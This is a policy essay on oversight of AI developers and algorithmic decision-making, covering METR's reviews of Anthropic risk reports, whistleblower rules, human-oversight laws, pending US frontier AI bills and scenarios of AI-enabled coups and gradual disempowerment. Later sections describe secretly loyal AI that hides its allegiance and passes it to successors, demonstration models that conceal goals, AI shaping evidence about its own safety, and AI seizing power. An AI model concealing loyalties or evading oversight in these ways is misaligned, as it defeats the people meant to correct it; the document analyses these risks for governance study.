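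METR was more critical of another report from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field.

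Some of that evidence appeared only after the company released the model, so it could not have justified that decision. A company can judge a risk correctly on inadequate grounds, but it will eventually misjudge one if it keeps relying on the same grounds.

METR reached a similar verdict in October 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Reassurance based on limited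 capability weakens with each new model.

These reviews give METR good access to information but almost no power over what Anthropic does. METR can't delay a model, but it can publish its disagreement, and under the 2026 policy the only limit on what it may say is its duty to protect confidential information. Under the same policy, Anthropic sends a report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then management has already decided. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having the review finished before the board and trust consider the report.

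The policy also requires an outside review only when a report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. Anthropic decides whether its models meet that definition, which requires them to be able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The redactions count as significant if any one of the chief executive, the scaling officer, the board or the trust judges them to be. This is a better arrangement than the first, since management can't avoid a review by deciding that the redactions are minor. Anthropic chooses the reviewer in consultation with the board and trust, and excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company. It calls the practice an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it. Proposed auditing standards are meant to fill that gap.

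### Staff who object

Employees often know about a problem before a board or a reviewer does, but they risk losing their jobs or shares, or being sued, if they speak about it. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI released former employees from them. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, though it had not tied them to shares, and said it was removing them.

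Companies can legitimately use confidentiality agreements to protect a model's design, but a ban on criticism is harder to defend because it also covers opinions. If the agreement is itself confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee has no criticism or isn't allowed to voice it. Anthropic's 2026 policy addresses both problems by requiring that any clause against criticism allow people to raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists.

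The policy also lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, to the scaling officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the scaling officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to protect complainants from retaliation, to update the board every quarter, and to tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk. Telling the public is optional. Most staff can read the complete risk reports, so they can compare them with the published versions and object if something important is missing.

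A promise against retaliation is easier to believe when someone outside the company can enforce it. In 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks the group worried about were not yet illegal. An employee who thinks a lawful release is reckless may therefore have no protected way to tell anyone.

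Employees who object to how their company handles AI risks can resign. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to the risks surged afterwards. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

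Someone who resigns publicly gives up a job, which makes their warning more credible but doesn't prove it. People who leave in protest are more alarmed than the average employee, and those who stay have salaries and shares that discourage them from agreeing. People who resign also lose their ability to act as a check from inside. Robinson can't correct the next safety report, and neither he nor Coxon will see the evidence behind it. The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023 were far more effective, because there were hundreds of them, they had somewhere else to work and they had not yet left. They reversed a decision by the body that was supposed to supervise the company, so collective pressure from staff can defeat a check as easily as support one.

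### Models that never leave the company

Many of these checks are tied to a model's release. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can test a model once it is on sale, and a company that publishes safety documents usually does so at launch. Sharma reports that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, a specialist team analyses how useful each model would be to cyberattackers before it is released. A model that a company uses only for its own work may go through none of these checks, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

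A model used only inside the company can matter more than one on sale. Anthropic's policy notes that AI systems used widely inside a major AI company could have opportunities to influence how their successors are trained and the evidence used to judge their safety. The company can also use its best model to speed up its research without selling it. A rule that delays a release therefore removes only part of the reason to build the model, and doesn't reduce the risks of using it internally.

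A gap between public and internal models already exists. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report refers to two internal models. One of them was the company's most capable model in mid-July, slightly better overall than any it had released. The public knows this because Anthropic's policy covers some internal models, not only released ones.

The extension still depends on the company's judgement. A risk report must cover an internal model if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, or if it is using the model for large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic has 30 days from deciding that a model qualifies, rather than from first using it, to publish a discussion of how the model changes its last report. If staff began using a model on 1 May and Anthropic decided on 1 July that it qualified,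 the public might not hear about it until 31 July. Until then, only the company's own staff, its directors and trustees, and any outsiders it had chosen to tell could object.

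## Laws, regulators and what happens in enforcement

Only a legislature can change a law, so a company can't rewrite it as it could its own safety policy. Laws also apply to organisations that would never volunteer to be checked. Many governments have used laws to require that a person review an algorithm's recommendations, usually without finding out whether the person can do it.

### Laws that put a person in the loop

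Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. They comprise 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores for American courts and child-protection services. Green sorted them by their main demand:

| Main demand | Documents | Example | Green's complaint |
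|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the rule |
| A person keeps discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on high-impact federal decisions | People often use their discretion badly |
| Human input must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | None of the documents defines the word |

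The counts cover only the documents Green collected from news, academic literature and searches for recent laws, not all the world's legislation. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern the risk scores.

Green's main objection is that people can't do what these policies require. Experiments on overseers support much of this, and he adds cases from real work. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at about three times the true rate. American judges often depart from the risk scores they receive, but frequently to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. Green also thinks the task is badly conceived, because an agency adopts an algorithm for predicting better than its staff, then has the same staff look for its errors, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

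Green also argues that a review that catches few errors does harm, because it makes a poor system look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Green argues that if the court doubted COMPAS, it should have kept the score from judges until the score was better.

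The reviewer can then take the blame as well. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He said the technology hadn't failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green would shift scrutiny to the period before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is reliable and that the decision suits a fixed rule. A decision that needs much individual judgement would stay with people if the algorithm was untrustworthy, and some uses, such as predictive policing, would be banned. If the agency planned to rely on human review, it would first have to test people and the algorithm together, starting with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject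 the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after the council has read a public report and voted.

One reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns reviewers who lacked the support they needed to do well. Allegheny County's screeners had the family's records as well as the score and caught many of the score's mistakes. The programmers who learned how their earlier answers had fared later caught more silent errors. Green accepts that some improvement is likely and calls its limit an open empirical question, but he doubts that training or better design can remove the problem.

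The remaining disagreement is over the burden of proof, and it is narrower than Green's title suggests. Most of the 41 policies let an agency assume that its reviewers catch errors, while Green would require it to show this first. His position seems right wherever this is easy to test. For example, a benefits office could mix 100 refusals known to be wrong into a pile of old claims and count how many its clerks find.

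Green also argues that very good oversight would make a system such as police facial recognition harder to oppose, even for people who think the police shouldn't have it at all. This argument can't be settled by a test. It concerns which systems a government should use, and it doesn't count against reviewing the systems that remain in use.

His alternative also depends on institutions that have weaknesses. Australia's Cabinet considered the Robodebt proposal before the scheme began, but the document did not mention income averaging. A city council that relies on an agency's report could miss something just as important. Publication would still have helped, because welfare lawyers could have objected before the first letter went out.

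### What Article 14 requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Green's survey included the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. Article 14, on human oversight, mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so an office like the clerk's would be a deployer.

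Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including a suitable interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The provider must build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

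Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the benefits clerk |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | She knows that it can mistake back pay for regular income |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a long run of correct refusals may make her careless |
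| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She can see which payments lie behind "income above limit" |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can pay the claim without sending it back to the same system |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt all refusals when she finds a fault |

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if legislators consider it disproportionate. The exception could cover an arrest like the one in Detroit. Even where the rule applies, two officers looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

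Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

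These articles deal well with two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the overseer's power and her knowledge. They do less for her attention, since knowing about automation bias doesn't cure it, and they don't mention her incentives. A manager could give the clerk training, full authority and a quota of forty claims an hour. To object, a regulator would have to argue that the quota denies her the "support" she needs.

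Article 14 also does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to plant errors and count how many are caught. A strict regulator might still read "effectively" in paragraph 1 as requiring such evidence. For most uses on the high-risk list, however, the provider assesses its own compliance before it sells the system, so the provider will be the first to interpret the word.

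### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed most of them until December 2027, and delayed those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, until August 2028.

Supporters of the delay had a practical case. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell providers how to satisfy requirements such as Article 14, and several governments had not yet appointed authorities to enforce those requirements. A company that complied in August 2026 would have had to guess what regulators wanted, and might have had to redesign its system when the standards arrived, an expense that small companies are least able to bear.

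Opponents answered that people refused a loan or a job in the meantime would go without the protection the legislature had promised them. The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption in the Act. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under the old timetable, a private lender's system that went on sale in 2027 would have had to comply from the start. It may now be exempt for as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

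The missing standards justify some of the delay, but not all. A provider may need a standard to know how an interface should display uncertainty, but a bank can give a trained employee the authority to overturn a refusal without one. The EU could therefore have kept the deployer's duties closer to the original date. Companies may also learn from the delay that slow standards bring later deadlines, and their own experts help write those standards.

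### A law whose scope employers decide

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 / 40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law doesn't forbid a tool with a low ratio, because lawmakers relied on publicity to deter employers from using biased tools.

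The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, defined this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't see how a recruiter weighs a score, and after a month of reading ranked lists, the recruiter may not know either. A nominal human role can therefore exempt an employer from the law, as it can under the rules against "solely" automated decisions.

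For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Under 5 per cent of the employers therefore had an audit that the students could find, but the other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit is no evidence of a breach.

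The published audits are also hard to interpret. Nearly all the impact ratios they reported were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them and published nothing. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 45 of those 50 publish nothing and everyone else publishes, the public sees 55 audits, 50 of which report a ratio of at least 0.8.

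An audit published by the Office of the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found the department's enforcement ineffective. The department relied on complaints and had received only two. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool that nobody has told them about. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about these tools didn't reach the right place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

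The explanation is that employers could ignore the risk of being fined, not that the penalties were weak. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year's use of an unaudited tool could cost about $546,500. A broader definition would have helped. So would a duty to register every screening tool, including those the employer considers exempt, because the city would at least have had a list to check.

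The AI Act similarly lets a provider conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. Article 14 then doesn't apply. But the provider has to document its reasoning, and the exemption never covers systems that profile people. A European regulator would therefore have documentation to request, which New York's regulator did not.

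### Companies' influence on the rules

Companies can narrow a rule's definitions without bribing a regulator. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry might capture it. The experts worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 described lobbying and other advocacy. Ten mentioned funding or other influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven mentioned the prestige that makes officials defer to companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

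These figures show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies use it or whether it changes a law. Seventeen people can't represent everyone who works on AI policy, and asking them about capture leads them to talk about it. They may also notice open lobbying more readily than private briefings. Wei and colleagues' list is mainly useful for deciding which channels to investigate.

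More direct evidence came in October 2026, when Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the main bill then before Congress and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

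Companies are entitled to propose laws, and a draft doesn't prove that anyone adopted it. The proposals that members of Congress published over the next seven weeks were stricter than the draft, and none would override stronger state laws. The leak may have contributed to this by giving critics a text to attack. If the draft had stayed private, its wording might have reached a bill without outsiders knowing where it came from.

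NetChoice, which represents technology companies, has also objected publicly. It told the Washington Examiner, for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that compulsory audits and data-sharing could endanger trade secrets. This is a reasonable concern about who may read an audit, but it doesn't justify having no audits.

### Whether the regulator has enough staff

A rule that requires a government body to assess each new model works only as well as that body can do the assessments. In the United States, that body would likely be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on one proposed federal framework, warns that the framework's testing requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". If CAISI can test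 four models a year and companies want to release twelve, it has to delay releases, do shallower tests or let eight models through untested, and companies will press for one of the last two options.

A draft law from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from evaluators and large developers, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money each year. Fees are steadier, but they make the regulator's budget depend partly on the companies it regulates. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises a later version of the proposal for barely establishing the office that would carry it out.

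### Who would test and who could block

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and each would let the government block dangerous models. They differ as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
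|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised version of a bill from July | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

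FRONTIER has changed the most. The June draft required a large developer to "retain" a licensed verification organisation, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the government would have decided which organisations qualified and the developer would have chosen and hired one. The organisation would have reported to both CAISI and the developer. The July bill made a new Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the bill also contained rules on conflicts of interest and asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to monitor whether there were enough verifiers.

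A licence protects against incompetent verifiers better than against lenient ones. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. A verifier that works equally for all five gets 20 per cent of its income from each, and one that works equally for two gets half from each. Either would risk losing that income if it failed a client, because the client could hire another verifier the next year. The regulator could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning verifiers itself or paying them from a common fund. MONITOR would face the same problem if developers could choose among its verifiers.

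*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues against having the government do the tests because adequate tests don't exist yet, and somebody has to build the science quickly and keep rebuilding it. Competing private organisations might do this better than a single agency. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with so few developers, government testing could be both faster and more independent. Under SAFE, the government would do the testing. Its evaluators would have no client to lose, but they would depend on Congress for money and could come under political pressure.

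The power to block a model has also changed from draft to draft. Under the June draft, a state or federal attorney general would have had to ask a court to block it. The July bill let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including one that a company used only internally. This would have closed part of the gap left by checks that begin at release. SAFE would also cover internal models, which its evaluators would test before a company used them. MONITOR would go further than FRONTIER by requiring approval for each public release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

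The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as METR found them to be when it reviewed Anthropic's evidence on misalignment. Under MONITOR, an uncertain official can hold a model back by withholding approval. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the official could have stopped the model only by convincing a judge that catastrophe was imminent. But under an approval system, officials who expect blame for a disaster and no credit for a useful product may delay harmless models.

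These proposals concern a different kind of harm from the ones in Green's survey. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as biological or nuclear weapons. Robodebt unlawfully claimed more than A$1 billion, but it did so through hundreds of thousands of separate letters. A similar scheme would therefore not meet the definition, and a benefits office would still need rules like Article 14.

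SAFE comes closest to joining the two subjects. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research. None of Green's seven documents defined "meaningful", but under SAFE a regulator could specify what it meant and demand evidence that overseers catch mistakes. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Its main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time a developer may have released several new generations of models.

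None of the three is law. The July version of FRONTIER went to committee the day after its printed date, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there. Trahan published a summary of her revision on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so the companies will choose their own auditors.

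## Scenario analysis of leaders who use AI to escape checks

Laws depend on people to enforce them. If Congress passed one of these bills and a company or a president ignored it, inspectors, judges and police officers would have to act, sometimes against their superiors' wishes. Some researchers fear that if AI could do these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need them. Nobody has yet seized power this way, so the researchers rely on scenarios, reasoned accounts of how it could happen.

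### People who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts by observing that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". A ruler needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, strike, leak documents or work slowly. Their ability to do so limits what a ruler can do, though most constitutions don't list it as a check. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of power in 2023 when they threatened to leave.

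Suppose an illegitimate order has to pass through ten officials, each of whom has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11 per cent. It rises when AI does the work:

| Who carries out the order | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| Ten people | 11% |
| Two people and eight AI systems that always obey | 64% |
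| Ten copies of one AI model that is as likely to refuse as a person | 80% |
| Ten AI systems that always obey | 100% |

The ten copies do worse than ten people because they share one disposition, so they all comply or all refuse. Replacing people with AI can therefore weaken this check even if the AI is no more obedient than they were. It could also strengthen the check, since a model that reliably refused such orders would stop them all.

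Real officials don't decide independently either. A leader appoints loyal subordinates and dismisses those who refuse, and soldiers watch to see which side is winning. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In those cases, most people only had to stay out of the way. The human check is therefore weaker than the figure for ten people suggests, and AI would remove less protection than it first appears. People who stay out of the way during a coup can still turn to strikes and civil disobedience afterwards, but Forethought argues that AI workers might make those ineffective too.

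### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought argues that advanced AI would make coups more likely, partly because a leader could have a workforce of AI systems loyal to him alone, whereas he has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff. Forethought expects considerable pressure to make AI in armies and governments follow the law, but describes how that pressure might fail. In one scenario, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. In another, an army hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival country. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. In a third, a popular president replaces officials with AI that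 puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let the plan proceed.

These scenarios don't require anyone to be planning a coup. The managers want more work done, and the president wants the government to carry out presidential policies. A safeguard may be left out for convenience, or in the robots' case overlooked in a rushed contract, and a plotter may take advantage of the gap years later.

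AI systems could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the public while advancing the interests of one person or a small group. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most dangerous potential source of such systems, especially if they have already replaced the employees who might have objected. If these systems helped build their successors, they could pass on the hidden loyalty. This would be an extreme example of a common cause, because an entire AI workforce might descend from a few compromised systems.

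Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These models show that concealment is possible, but not that any developer has used it to gain power. Outsiders would find a hidden loyalty hardest to detect if the developer were technically far ahead of the body inspecting it. This difference would be a smaller version of the gap Rost describes.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have sole use of AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development. They could defend the restriction as a security measure, perhaps sincerely. The gap between companies' internal and public models, still small at Anthropic in July 2026, could become much wider if AI took over AI research and one project pulled ahead of its rivals. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties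 more dangerous, because the people with a reason to hide them would have better tools than the people looking for them.

A leader could use AI to escape checks even if developers never lose control of it. If developers learn to make AI do exactly what someone wants, it may end up obeying one person. If they fail without realising it, a leader might stage a coup with systems that only seem loyal, and Forethought thinks those systems could later take power for themselves. Research that makes AI easier to control therefore reduces the danger of AI seizing power but not the danger of a leader using AI to do so, and it could even make a single ruler more secure.

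### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower way for people to lose control, in which nobody needs to seek power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they have a reason to look after the people who provide them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

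In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people earn money by working, and their spending gives companies a reason to produce what they want. If AI does the work, wages shrink and the people who used to earn them have less influence.

A government could have less reason to heed its citizens if most of its tax revenue came from AI companies. Suppose a state gets £80 of every £100 in tax from people's wages and spending, and £20 from companies' profits. A general strike would soon threaten most of its income. If AI companies later provide £90 of every £100, the same strike would threaten at most £10, and the government would have more reason to please the companies. Everyone would still have a vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring what voters want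 between elections, and it might have better tools for influencing how they vote.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process, with companies that insist on strict human oversight losing business to those that let AI decide. The winners can then spend money persuading politicians and the public to accept more automation, which makes it harder for voters to protect people's role in the economy. Making each AI system do what its designer wants doesn't solve this, because the designers are under the same competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

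A coup has identifiable culprits and happens at a particular time, so a judge or a general can recognise it and refuse to take part. Gradual disempowerment may never present a clear point at which to refuse. If a benefits office cuts its clerk's review time from ninety seconds to sixty, then thirty, and finally removes her, each step may look like a small saving. However, a slow process leaves time to respond. For example, people might keep a good income through share ownership or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but point out that people could be comfortable and still have little say in what the economy produces.

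Oil-rich countries provide a rough test of the argument about tax, because their governments can also live on income that requires few workers. Several are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can evidently outlast some of the government's dependence on citizens that helped to create them. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals, courts and army, whereas the government in the scenario does not.

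### How much the scenarios assume

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI would have to become far more capable to notably raise the risk of a coup, including being able to control robots that could fully replace soldiers. AI has improved quickly since then. But AI systems with singular or secret loyalties become dangerous only after armies and governments have handed over much of their work to AI, which doesn't happen automatically as models improve.

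Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. Two of them developed this view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see existing institutions as stabilising but in need of serious reform.

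Their argument about society in general also applies to coups. If ministries need ten years to adopt AI, a president can't replace the civil service with it before the next election, and thousands of officials can still object in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, exclusive access will be harder to get.

But the obstacles that slow adoption are largely people and procedures, and a head of state has unusual power over both. A president may be able to order a department to start using AI by the spring, while a drug company can't abolish clinical trials it finds inconvenient. Forethought also expects military competition to push armies into adopting AI before adequate safeguards exist. Exclusive access needs even less adoption, because a single company using its own models might be enough. The argument about pace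 also does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues, who already assume gradual change.

Detailed scenarios can also seem more likely than they are. If a story requires five events, and each has a 60 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has only about an 8 per cent chance. Other stories may lead to the same outcome, which makes that outcome more likely, but nobody has real figures for either calculation. Forethought calls its scenarios of loyal AI "worryingly plausible" and believes that countermeasures could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels. The scenarios can't establish either claim. They are more useful for identifying which checks would have to fail and which of those checks depend on the same person.

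### Safeguards that a leader might remove

Forethought accepts that a leader powerful enough to stage a coup may also be powerful enough to cancel the rules against it, but still thinks safeguards would help. One person can't alone remove safeguards such as government oversight of AI companies or terms of service that a company enforces by technical means. Others would be harder to remove if they caused little inconvenience and many people understood the reasons for them. A leader might also never consider seizing power without a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent.

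How shared control restrains a leader depends on who the leader is. A president who directs the government's overseers is still restrained by a company's terms of service, and a chief executive who may be able to rewrite those terms is still restrained by government oversight. Because each is a check on the other, both checks could fail if the two worked together, like the auditor and the contractor in Tirole's model.

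The reply about opportunity is more persuasive because it doesn't require a safeguard to survive a determined attack. It also fits Forethought's scenarios, in which leaders acquire obedient AI for everyday reasons before anyone has thought of a coup. Agreeing on whom military robots obey before the army buys them might be enough to keep leaders from considering one.

One recent dispute resembles part of a scenario. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* reports that the US Department of Defense retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and tried to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A company's terms can therefore act as a check on a government, but the government can punish the company for keeping them. The dispute isn't evidence that anyone wanted to seize power, since a defence department may have ordinary military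 reasons for wanting fewer restrictions.

Forethought adds that even powerful leaders should want strong protections, because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is strongest now, while several companies and countries are closely matched, and it would be less persuasive to any leader who came to expect to win.

### Should an AI refuse an order?

If AI replaces people who could have refused, developers could train it to refuse as well. Forethought recommends rules requiring AI systems to follow the law, and requiring those used for AI research to refuse to help anyone circumvent security or insert a secret loyalty. Supporters call the general idea law-following AI. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic likewise asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is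 Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that the constitution is meant to give Claude "good judgment" and "ethical character" rather than a hard-coded list of rules.

Laws have the advantage of being public, and courts can settle what they mean. But a leader can prepare a coup with lawful orders, as in the scenario of the AI engineers, or change the law first. Good judgement could cover those cases, but outsiders can't easily predict how a model will judge.

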